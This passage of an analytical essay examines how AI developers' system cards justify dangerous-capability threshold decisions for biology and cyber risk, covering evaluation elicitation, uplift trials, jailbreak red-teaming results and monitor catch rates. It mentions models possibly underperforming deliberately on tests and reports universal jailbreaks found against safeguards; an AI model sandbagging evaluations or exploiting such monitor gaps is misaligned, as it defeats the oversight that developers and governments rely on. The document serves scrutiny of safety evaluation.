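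The best defence of acting on "cannot rule out" is that a firm answer wouldn't make the model any safer. If "crossed" and "cannot rule out" lead to the same safeguards, a developer may do better to spend its time improving those safeguards than proving it needs them. Doctors similarly skip a test when a disease is so likely that they would treat it even after a negative result.

I find no fault with that defence as it applies to the safeguards on that one model, but other decisions also depend on the answer. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the extra protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold, and governments need to know whether the danger has arrived. A developer could answer much of the objection if, when it makes the call, it published what evidence would settle the question and when it expects to have that evidence. Those are close to the falsification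 conditions that Reed and colleagues found missing from all three system cards they examined.

### Why is the next threshold up ruled out?

In May 2025 Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, but it had determined that the model did not need ASL-4. A sceptic will notice that this was convenient, because ASL-3 safeguards were ready and Anthropic had not yet specified ASL-4 safeguards. Its policy allowed release only if the model was far enough below the next thresholds, so it could not have released the model if it had left the ASL-4 question undecided. Anthropic later wrote that it had been able to adopt ASL-3 at reasonable cost, but that the strong protections it had envisaged for higher levels might be impossible without collective action.

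The formula shows how this could affect a company's judgement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that safeguards for the lower threshold cost 1% of the harm they would prevent, while meeting the higher standard would mean withholding the model, at a cost of 6% of the harm. A 2% chance of being over the threshold would then justify the safeguards but not withholding the model. The company might write "cannot rule out" about the lower threshold and "ruled out" about the higher one, although the probability was the same for both.

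A reader will take "ruled out" as a statement about what the model can do, and the affirmative case in Anthropic's policy was supposed to be about capabilities. A company can reasonably accept more risk when avoiding it has greater downsides, but if the downsides of delay influenced the judgment, the company should say so separately.

A good reply is that the two thresholds are far apart. For weapons, the lower one concerned help to people with a basic science education, while the higher one concerned substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme that already had expert teams. A model could easily be useful to the first group and offer little to the second. In that case *p* is much lower for the higher threshold, and the two calls are consistent.

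Outsiders can test this reply by comparing the evidence for the two decisions. A quick test that most models pass cannot rule out either threshold. The company needs harder tests to rule out the higher one, and they should be at least as demanding as those it found inconclusive for the lower one. A company could also commit itself before it has the results. Anthropic used to promise to define its tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It dropped that promise in March 2025, explaining that thresholds do not naturally come in neat levels.

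Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of biological or chemical weapons gets protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the industry as a whole but does not promise to adopt them alone. It can now more easily admit that a model may be over the higher threshold, but the drawback is that the admission obliges it to do less than before.

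The 2026 policy also defines one threshold so that the burden of proof falls on developers. Anthropic recommends that they argue for an AI system's safety as soon as it is "plausible" that the system could seriously sabotage the people using it, even if no one has shown that it can.

### Does the rule decide anything about release?

A "cannot rule out" finding mostly decides which safeguards a model needs. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could release a model with this finding only after showing that the ASL-3 safeguards worked and that the model was far enough below the next thresholds. The finding itself was never a reason to release a model, and it was a reason to withhold one only if the safeguards were missing or inadequate.

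The formula has the same limit, because it compares release with safeguards to release without them and leaves out the option of not releasing the model. To include that option, a developer has to count the benefits of release and the harm that gets past the safeguards. Suppose that *L* is 1,000 units of harm, that the burden of using the safeguards is equivalent to 10 units, and that they prevent 90% of the harm. The cut-off for using them is then about 1.1%, so they are worth having whether *p* is 2% or 44%. But the total expected loss from a protected release is 12 units if *p* is 2% and 54 units if *p* is 44%. Although "cannot rule out" could describe both cases, the developer should release the model only in the first if its benefits are worth 40 units.

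Anthropic could answer that its policy had already addressed this problem. The company intended the required safeguards to make the risk acceptable for a model that had definitely crossed the threshold. If they do, they are also good enough for a model with only a 2% or 44% chance of having crossed it, so nobody needs to know *p*.

This is a strong answer when the safeguards are that good. The model also can't be too far over the threshold, which is why Anthropic had to check the next threshold as well. But if a company finds the remaining risk acceptable partly because the model is probably harmless, the release depends on *p*, and outsiders cannot judge the release without at least a rough range for *p*.

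## When a report says a model is below the threshold, what supports it?

A developer most needs a good argument when it concludes that a model is below the threshold, because a mistake may mean releasing a dangerous model without safeguards. To check the argument, a reader needs to know which tests determined the conclusion and what results would have reversed it.

Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published by AI Lab Watch in June 2025, was probably the first systematic attempt to answer this question. Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published results that often looked strong but did not explain why those results indicated safety. He did not try to show that the models were dangerous. The models covered are now several generations old, so the article is of little use for assessing current ones, but it gives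 a baseline for judging later reports.

### Four claims from 2025

OpenAI placed its o3 model below the High threshold for biology, although it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It reported four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. According to Stein-Perlman, o3 did well on the first, which OpenAI described as nearing saturation, and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. Readers therefore had scores and something to compare them with, but no explanation of why a model with those scores was still below High.

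OpenAI may have had a good reason to place the model below the threshold. A model could be excellent at answering written questions but not much use for guiding a novice through months of laboratory work. In that case, OpenAI based its conclusion on something other than the four tests, and it needed to explain what that was.

Google DeepMind gave a clearer reason for Gemini 2.5 Pro, saying the model did not yet "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" of making a weapon. In support, it published scores on six multiple-choice tests with no human comparison, and mentioned open-ended red teaming without giving the results. It did not explain what the scores showed about the model's abilities. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether DeepMind thought the model was weaker than a human expert or safe even if it was stronger. The first view would have been hard to defend,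 since Reed and colleagues later found that the model beat experts on three of the six tests.

Anthropic published many test results for Claude Sonnet 4, but readers could not tell how they led to its conclusion about the threshold. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covered about ten kinds of biology evaluation, from trials with human participants to questions about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Anthropic gave many of these tests their own thresholds, but it mostly did not explain what reaching one would mean or which tests its conclusion depended on.

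Anthropic also pointed out repeatedly that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. That comparison doesn't help much, because Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 was over the threshold. If Opus 4 was well over it, a somewhat weaker model could be over it too. Stein-Perlman noticed another problem with one of the tests, a set of biology research questions called LAB-Bench. Anthropic had declared it saturated for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and no longer valid for ruling out danger, but did not mention that warning in the Claude 4 card.

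The fourth claim concerned hacking. OpenAI wrote that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Yet Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent, had solved 70% of them without using the internet. OpenAI had not given a cut-off, so readers could not tell how close 70% was to "sufficient". It was easier to assess OpenAI's other reason, that its models could not get through realistic simulated networks unless the testers gave them code for the solution.

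Anthropic even left out some scores. It named two sets of network challenges as its key indicators of catastrophic cyber risk. On one, Opus 4 solved two of four challenges, where Sonnet 3.7 had solved none. On the other, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 did "generally" better than Sonnet 3.7, which had passed two of the three. DeepMind did not give cut-offs for its cyber tests either, but a missing cut-off matters less when a model fails nearly everything, and AI Lab Watch accepted that DeepMind's scores were low enough to suggest its model was safe.

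### How low scores can be wrong

A low score may only reflect weak elicitation. Companies published too little about their elicitation for a systematic check, so Stein-Perlman's review gives examples it calls "cherry-picked." These examples show how large the error can be, but not its typical size.

Meta had used some cyber tests to rule out dangerous capabilities in a model. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, success on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was right that the model lacked dangerous cyber capabilities, but the original scores were not good evidence for that, and the same method could have passed a dangerous model.

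How a company combines repeated attempts can matter as much. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts, and got about 0.72. The same model can produce both numbers. For example, a model that scores 0.75 on one attempt in five and zero on the rest averages 0.15, but its expected best score over 16 independent attempts is about 0.73.

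The higher figure is often closer to real use, but OpenAI and Anthropic still allowed one attempt at such tasks. Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten, reasoning that developers could probably get a model that succeeds 10% of the time to succeed much more often.

Different testers can also get very different scores from the same model. On part of RE-Bench, a collection of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and the newer Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, had already measured Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic had cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic's weaker elicitation was the reason, but allowed that the company might have a good excuse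 and wanted it to explain.

Better elicitation takes money and staff time, but Stein-Perlman thought it should be easy for companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. The latter is close to what the STREAM checklist calls falsification conditions.

### Gemini 3 Pro

Five months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came much closer to this in cybersecurity. Google used two sets of challenges. The first tests separate skills, such as writing an attack for a known flaw, and Google focused on the 12 hardest tasks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of them, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, which put it above the alert threshold. It solved two of the 11 through an unintended shortcut, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them properly and, to be cautious, counted them.

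Google then tested Gemini 3 Pro on a second set of 13 harder challenges, each simulating a whole attack with several stages to complete in order. The model completed none, and Google DeepMind cited this as confirmation that it was below the critical level. The test was not artificially hard to pass, since Google allowed between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted a single success as a solution. A reader can see which test decided the matter and roughly how Google ran it.

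The cybersecurity chapter gives no number of completed attacks that would have put the model at the critical level. Google's experts look at the results and then decide whether the model has reached it. If the next model completes two of the 13 attacks, readers won't know whether to expect Google to place it at that level.

The test also doesn't match the threshold. A model reaches Google's critical level if it helps attackers enough to add harm at severe scale, but the 13 challenges test whether a model can carry out an attack alone. A model that can't may still do the hardest parts for a human attacker. Google DeepMind argues that AI could make attacks cheaper by fully or partly automating key skills, and Gemini 3 Pro's score of 11 out of 12 suggests that it could automate a good deal. Its zero on the 13 challenges is strong evidence that it could not replace a team of hackers, but weaker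 evidence that it would not save them much work. The chapter does not estimate how much work it would save.

For biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google describes its judgment about the threshold as a "holistic, expert-led decision", and it gives far more of the evidence than it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Experts tried to get the model's help with each stage of detailed attack scenarios and compared its answers with what they could find on the web. The model mostly saved them time. Its answers were usually accurate but contained little that was new, and they lacked the detail that someone with modest resources would need. Outside testers of its chemical and biological abilities reached a similar view, and found that it sometimes hindered people with less technical training.

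Google DeepMind in effect treats its multiple-choice tests as rule-out tests, which helps explain the puzzle about o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The knowledge they test is necessary for causing harm but not sufficient, so beating experts doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but it does mean the tests can't support the conclusion that the model is below the threshold. For Gemini 3 Pro, that conclusion had to rest mainly on the experts' view that its answers were not new or detailed enough, and the chapter does not specify how much newer or more detailed they would have had to be.

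Google had also changed its rules in the meantime. Under the old framework, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for these weapons, and Google at first could not rule out the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench and about the same on virology, yet did not reach the alert threshold. Google explains that the new framework is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The change may well be an improvement, but anyone who compared only the labels would think the newer model was less dangerous.

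The report's clearest argument is about AI research. RE-Bench covers only a small part of what AI researchers do, so Google DeepMind reasons that a model with a low score on it is unlikely to speed up research much. Google DeepMind counted the best of 16 attempts on most tasks. It used the average on the one task where the model can't see its own score and so couldn't pick its best attempt. The overall score was still well below the alert threshold.

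### Grok 4.20

Progress since 2025 has not been uniform. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, gives the model's scores before safeguards next to human ones, which DeepMind had not done for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Test | What it covers | Grok 4.20 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Knowledge relevant to weapons | 91% | 61% |
| WMDP, chemistry | Knowledge relevant to weapons | 90% | 43% |
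| Virology Capabilities Test | Fixing virology procedures | 54% | 22% |
| ProtocolQA | Fixing common laboratory procedures | 79% | 79% |
| CloningScenarios | Multi-step genetics problems | 67% | 60% |
| FigQA | Reading figures in biology papers | 66% | 77% |

xAI did not state in the card whether these results put the model above or below any threshold, or which scores would have mattered. It wrote that it had released the model with safeguards "appropriate for its capability threshold", and that with those safeguards it did not think the model posed significantly more risk than earlier generations. Any cut-off would have to come from xAI's separate safety framework, which the card cites.

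xAI's summary of the results also contains a mistake. It lists CloningScenarios among the tests on which the model did worse than people, but its own table has the model ahead by seven points. That leaves FigQA as the only one of the six on which humans did better. The error matters because xAI offered these two tests as the model's weak spots.

xAI did add filters for restricted biological and chemical knowledge "in response to these results", so it seems to have found them worrying. It also noted that the human scores probably understate what a specialist could do in their own field. Neither remark tells a reader how close the model was to needing more protection.

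On hacking, xAI compared Grok 4.20 with other models. Grok 4.20 solved 53% of the challenges in CyBench, a public test. Because this did not exceed what the best existing models could do, xAI did not believe that the model substantially increased the risk. But a comparison with rivals can't show that a model is below a fixed threshold, since the rival models could all pass the threshold at about the same time.

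### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic now calls its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1, which covers known weapons, and CB-2, which covers new kinds. It already treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

Anthropic has found it increasingly hard to judge whether a model is below the higher threshold, CB-2. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In November it put the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 too. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of the model. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser ones.

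The reasoning is clearest in Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic named four weaknesses that in its view kept the model below CB-2: it had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, misjudged technical matters, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. For example, testers found doses and yields that turned out to be guesses, and quantities that were wrong by about a factor of ten.

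The experts had rated the model's help from 0 to 4, with 4 meaning rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. No expert had yet given any model a 4. Anthropic does not say in its account of these tests whether a 4 would be a trigger for CB-2, though a 4 seems an obvious trigger because CB-2 is about replacing world-leading experts. Nor does it say whether a single expert's 4 would be enough.

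Another exercise suggested the opposite. Five teams, each with a biologist and a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Only two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell those two teams' plans from the other three, and the best team without a plant disease specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the exercise's organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. The specialists kept a small advantage because they noticed technical problems that the model missed. Matching a plant pathologist is also easier than matching one of the best weapons scientists. Still, the result was evidence that the model had reached CB-2, and Anthropic's summary of its decision does not explain how much weight it gave the result.

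*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the website of the group MCNAIR, agreed that the model was unlikely to have reached CB-2 but criticised the support for that conclusion, which came mostly from perhaps fewer than ten experts. (Anthropic had also relied on people's impressions when it surveyed its staff about Claude Opus 4.6.) In an automated test of designing RNA sequences, the reviewers estimated that the human competitors had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, so the model might have done better with more. They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had given outsiders access to assess other risks.

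Three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also put Opus 5.5 below CB-2, partly because it had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered "disqualifying". This is the closest any of these companies comes to saying what would change its conclusion on biology. If the weaknesses were fixed, Anthropic would presumably have to reconsider. But poor judgement is a matter of degree, and no one outside the company knows how much the model's judgement would have to improve.

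Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the graders' estimate that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the Mythos 5.2 plans without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Most participants thought that without it they could not have finished in the 16 hours available. But no plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic still found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". If the two exercises were comparable, the estimated time saved grew by almost 80% between models released seven weeks apart. Whether that increase is large depends on where the threshold is, and Mowshowitz asked Anthropic to clarify what higher number would have triggered it.

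Mowshowitz nevertheless agreed with the decision, judging that the improvement was modest and unlikely to have taken the model over the threshold. This agreement carries some weight because Mowshowitz rejected Anthropic's conclusion about automated research in the same review. But Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, suddenly increasing what they can do, and doubted that Anthropic's tests would detect this in advance. A judgment that a model is below the threshold because of those failures could therefore prove wrong after release, if a clever user finds a way around them.

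A series of modest improvements may also put the latest model over the threshold, even though no model looked alarming when compared with the one before it.

### Setting the trigger beforehand

Part of the difficulty is having only one threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that when a threshold describes the finished capability, any missing piece counts as a reason to say "not crossed". The weaknesses Anthropic lists for Mythos 5.1 count in this way. If a company instead announced intermediate levels before testing, the same partial evidence could trigger a response, and the company would have to justify not escalating. The article accepts that some judgement would remain, but the company would have less room to reinterpret results it did not like.

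Google's alert thresholds already do some of this. Gemini 3 Pro reached one in cybersecurity, and Google responded with results from a harder test. However, intermediate levels would not catch a model that jumped past them, and companies can change them between models, as Google's change to its weapons threshold shows. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists a change to the company's threshold for new weapons. A company that makes such a change could report the next model's results against both the old and new levels, so that readers could tell whether a different label was due to the model or the rule.

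## What did developers do when they could not rule a capability out?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released models under precautionary designations, which means they treated a model as if it had crossed a danger threshold without having determined that it had. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, OpenAI with ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and Google with Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026.

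An outsider can follow each decision through the six steps from test score to release. A step counts as stated if the developer gave its conclusion and the main reasons for it, partly stated if it left out important reasons, and missing if it gave neither.

### Claude Opus 4

The most direct evidence on biology came from an uplift trial, which compares what people can do with and without a model. Anthropic asked participants to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and outside graders scored the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%. Those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63%, and those with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%.

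Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of about 2.5. This was below the 2.8 that Anthropic had estimated as the limit for acceptable risk, but the company still did not rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold. The narrow margin is a good reason for that, since the factor would have been about 2.9 if the people without the model had averaged 22% instead of 25%.

Anthropic gave two other reasons for its doubt. Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. These findings show that the model had improved, but not how close it was to the threshold.

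The safeguards were also only partly a response to these results. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next top model even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them, because it wanted to have them ready early and start improving them. Anthropic therefore took the fourth step before the first three. Bad enough results could still have forced it to add protections, but reassuring results were unlikely to make it launch with fewer.

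In its report on the new protections, Anthropic said in one sentence, without giving reasons, that Opus 4 did not need the next level, ASL-4. The evidence is in the system card, where Anthropic reported tests of creative and computational biology and a separate round of expert red teaming for ASL-4.

Anthropic explained the safeguards much more fully. Its policy called for protections "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of an internal document, argues that Anthropic met this standard. Anthropic took the standard to mean putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It acknowledged that someone could reasonably read the standard more strictly, as covering unlikely paths too or requiring safeguards that never fail.

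Anthropic was mainly concerned about a universal jailbreak, which gets a model to answer most or all of the harmful questions in a field. It had held a public contest to find one. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average.

That is good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence about the filters on Opus 4. Contestants attacked an earlier set of filters with questions about chemical weapons, whereas the Opus 4 filters at first covered only biological weapons. The new filters were also smaller, and Anthropic had tuned them to block fewer legitimate requests, so it warned that they might be easier to beat. It had also tested the new filters and found a few potentially effective jailbreaks that it knew how to fix.

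Anthropic wrote that the remaining risk "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". It considered its protection weaker against someone who needed only a little help from the model, or who chose a kind of weapon it had not focused on. It thought these cases were less likely but was unsure. Readers can learn from this where the remaining risk lies, but not how much of it Anthropic was prepared to accept.

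### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent can search the web, operate a browser and run code. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry, although the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025).

OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had already been very close to the High threshold, and that several minor improvements together could take a model over it.

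In *ChatGPT Agent*, a review published by AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman found that the agent performed similarly to models like o3 on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI had placed o3 below High three months earlier. If OpenAI could not rule out High for the agent, it can have had only slightly better grounds for ruling it out for o3. Yet in the agent's system card, OpenAI still described o4-mini, released alongside o3, as not High in biology.

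The scores point in different directions:

- On fixing published laboratory procedures, the agent beat OpenAI's earlier models but did worse than the median expert, who scored 42%.
- On questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, it beat the 63% scored by a strong individual expert (the 80th percentile) but not the 80% that experts achieved by consensus.
- On virology, it did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the human average of 40%.
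- On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, it got four right, against an average of 1.5 for o3.

SecureBio, which ran the last of these tests, had trouble with some of the others. OpenAI disclosed that, partway through, the agent began answering after one short step instead of searching and reasoning at length, and its scores fell below o3's. Those low scores are therefore poor evidence of safety.

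Seven experts also each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience, but that novices would still need practical skills and judgement. Some of the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. Since the High threshold is about novices, this suggests the model was below it. But the experts worried about resourceful, persistent novices, and OpenAI did not explain how it weighed that worry against the other evidence.

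Fortune (2025) quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who couldn't say for sure that the model would enable a novice but thought releasing it without thorough safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". His statement makes the decision rule clear, but not how likely the danger had to be before the rule applied.

OpenAI ruled out the next level, Critical, with more specific evidence. Outside experts tried to get the model to help them design new biological threats and rated none of its attempts as Critical. They found that it summarised published research well but added little to existing resources.

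The safeguards had several layers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse, ran two automated monitors over all traffic, banned suspicious accounts and paid outsiders to report jailbreaks. It gave figures for the separate layers:

| Layer | What OpenAI tested it on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Difficult prompts from expert red teamers | 87.9% safe answers |
| First monitor | Finding conversations about biology | 96.0% found |
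| Second monitor | Finding dangerous content in difficult cases | 83.8% found |

OpenAI did not publish a combined figure for the three layers. If they failed independently, about 2.4% of the difficult requests would get through all of them (0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838)). The true figure could be much higher, because a prompt that gets past the model may also get past the monitors. It could also be lower, because the second monitor's test included jailbreaks that had gotten past an earlier version of it.

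It did test whether novices could get useful help from the product as a whole. People with scientific training outside biology took two written quizzes about making biological weapons, one with the agent and one without.

| Quiz | Average without the agent | Average with it |
|---|---|---|
| First agent of concern | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Second agent of concern | 37.8% | 36.9% |

OpenAI designed this study to detect a large effect and concluded that there was none. The results support that conclusion but do not rule out a smaller benefit, especially on the first quiz. Later in the card, OpenAI cited the study as showing that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift", which is a stronger claim than the study supports.

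Outside testers also found weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched all of them. The research group FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three ways past some of the defences, but none past all of them. It thought the agent was harder to jailbreak for biology than comparable models it had tested, but warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning.

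OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, mainly because it expected that new universal jailbreaks would be hard to find and that it would catch people who used them. Its internal advisory group based this finding on a fuller report that OpenAI did not publish. Stein-Perlman noticed that OpenAI also had not said whether it had the security against theft that a High model requires.

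### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI gave a much clearer reason for its next precautionary designation, which was in cybersecurity. It rates a model High in this area if the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of valuable software flaws.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company studied past incidents that had caused severe harm and found that all required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose one test for each skill. In its view, a model must do well on all three tests to be High, but this alone does not prove that it is High.

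GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three rule-out tests, so OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out the possibility" that the model had High capability.

| Test | Skill | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag | Finding and using flaws | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench | Consistency | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Whole attacks | 53% | 80% |

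This comes close to the falsification conditions that Reed and colleagues wanted. Readers know which tests mattered and how OpenAI combined them. They don't know the pass marks, but they can guess one. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach High because it was not consistent enough, and CVE-Bench was OpenAI's test of consistency. If that test alone decided the result, the pass mark was between 87% and 90%.

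OpenAI ran 34 of the CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the gap between the two models is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be luck. The larger change was on Cyber Range, where the new model solved 12 of 15 simulated attacks and GPT-5.2-Codex solved eight. That test is also somewhat noisy, since the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had solved nine.

OpenAI disclosed that its simulated networks had no active defenders and were tidier than real ones. It also reported that in two scenarios the model found a shortcut the designers had not intended. After OpenAI closed the shortcuts, the model solved one scenario in the intended way and failed the other.

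Results from outside testers were mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than the general-purpose GPT-5.2 Thinking in any of three categories of hacking task, although the two models used different supporting software. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of a separate set of realistic attacks with many stages, which is evidence against it reaching High by the first route, automating whole attacks.

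The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, used the model to look for new flaws in real software and found some. This is relevant to the second route, but it doesn't show that the model could do the work alone, because the center's own experts were involved. OpenAI reported both sets of results without explaining how they affected its decision. Neither set would have changed the designation under OpenAI's rule, because the model had already passed the three tests.

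OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, monitored conversations and tracked suspicious accounts. Logged-in users got the advanced hacking abilities by default, but those who used them heavily had to verify their identity. OpenAI claimed that the risk was low, but it also had other reasons for releasing the model. It wanted defenders to benefit, and it expected similar abilities to spread quickly anyway.

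The monitor's test results were less reassuring than those for ChatGPT agent. On difficult cases, it caught 77.8% of dangerous prompts and 88.8% of dangerous answers, and about three-quarters of the answers it flagged were false alarms. Red teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six complete ones. In a second exercise, they found 132 cases the monitor should have blocked but didn't.

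OpenAI judged the jailbreaks "not blocking" and decided to fix them later. It pointed out that the monitor was only one layer and beating it had taken a lot of effort. But the UK AI Security Institute needed only about 10 hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests with up to 200 attempts at each.

This weakens OpenAI's main argument about residual risk, which was again that universal jailbreaks would be hard to find. The institute's staff are unusually skilled, though, and someone who made 200 attempts at a forbidden request would probably attract attention. So the case for release depended heavily on OpenAI catching suspicious accounts in time, and it published no figures on how quickly it could do that. (A watchdog later disputed whether the safeguards met OpenAI's own rules.)

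### Gemini 4 Argon

Google later reached the same position. Its Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's Helen King said that no model had yet reached a critical level in biology. If one did and Google lacked the right safeguards, she told Axios, "we would not be launching" (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026).

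*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the new model on 30 September as a tool for coding, office work and cyber defence. Google released the model more widely on 13 October and published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) the same day. This time Google could not rule out the critical level in either biology or cybersecurity.

The cybersecurity decision is easy to follow from the scores. Argon completed all 12 of Google's simulated attacks, and the previous generation had completed five. Google had rated Gemini 3 Pro below the critical level largely because the model failed every attack in an earlier set, and Google could not make that argument for Argon.

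A perfect score does not show that the model was over the threshold, because simulated attacks test real-world harm only indirectly. The test is now saturated, so Google will need a harder one for later models.

Google examined whether low scores in biology could be misleading, either because testers failed to elicit the model's full ability or because the model recognised tests and did badly on purpose. It also brought in outside testers for biology and cybersecurity.

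Because Google could not argue that the model was incapable of harm, it used safety cases, which are written, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. These cases relied on safeguards that included training, filters that run during use, monitoring and action against accounts after launch, and a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program. Google assessed how much dangerous use the safeguards covered and how well they resisted attack.

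In outside tests, jailbreaks unlocked less than 1% of the biological sub-tasks tried. This figure is more useful than a count of jailbreaks because it measures how much dangerous help an attacker got. Its significance depends on which sub-tasks were unlocked. Unlocking 1% would help very little if an attacker needed help with all of the many steps in making a weapon, but it could be enough for an attacker stuck on a single step if that step was among those unlocked. The result also depends on how long the testers tried and how skilled they were.

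### The four decisions compared

The table's grades for Gemini 4 Argon cover only the scores and the safeguards. Google made the rest of its argument in the safety cases, and the headline results don't give enough information to judge that part.

| Step | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test scores | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated for cybersecurity: 12 of 12 attacks |
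| 2. What the model can do | Partly stated: the meaning of most scores is unexplained | Partly stated: no account of how OpenAI weighed mixed expert views | Partly stated: no account of how OpenAI weighed conflicting outside results | Assessed with the help of outside testers |
| 3. Threshold call | Partly stated: better than the last model, with no account of what would settle it | Partly stated: small gains add up, with no line given | Stated: passed all three required tests, though the pass marks are missing | Could not rule out the critical level in biology or cybersecurity |
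| 4. Safeguards | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| 5. Residual risk | Partly stated: weak spots named, no acceptable level given | Partly stated: no figure for all layers together | Partly stated: known jailbreaks accepted, no figures on catching attackers | Under 1% of biological sub-tasks unlocked |
| 6. Release decision | Partly stated: safeguards met Anthropic's reading of its standard | Partly stated: advisory group found safeguards sufficient | Partly stated: same finding, plus benefits to defenders | Relied on safety cases |

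The developers were undecided for different reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI based their 2025 decisions largely on comparisons with their earlier models. An outsider can't apply this comparison to the next model, because almost every new model is better than the one before. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI used fixed pass-or-fail tests, and anyone who knew the pass marks could apply the same rule again.

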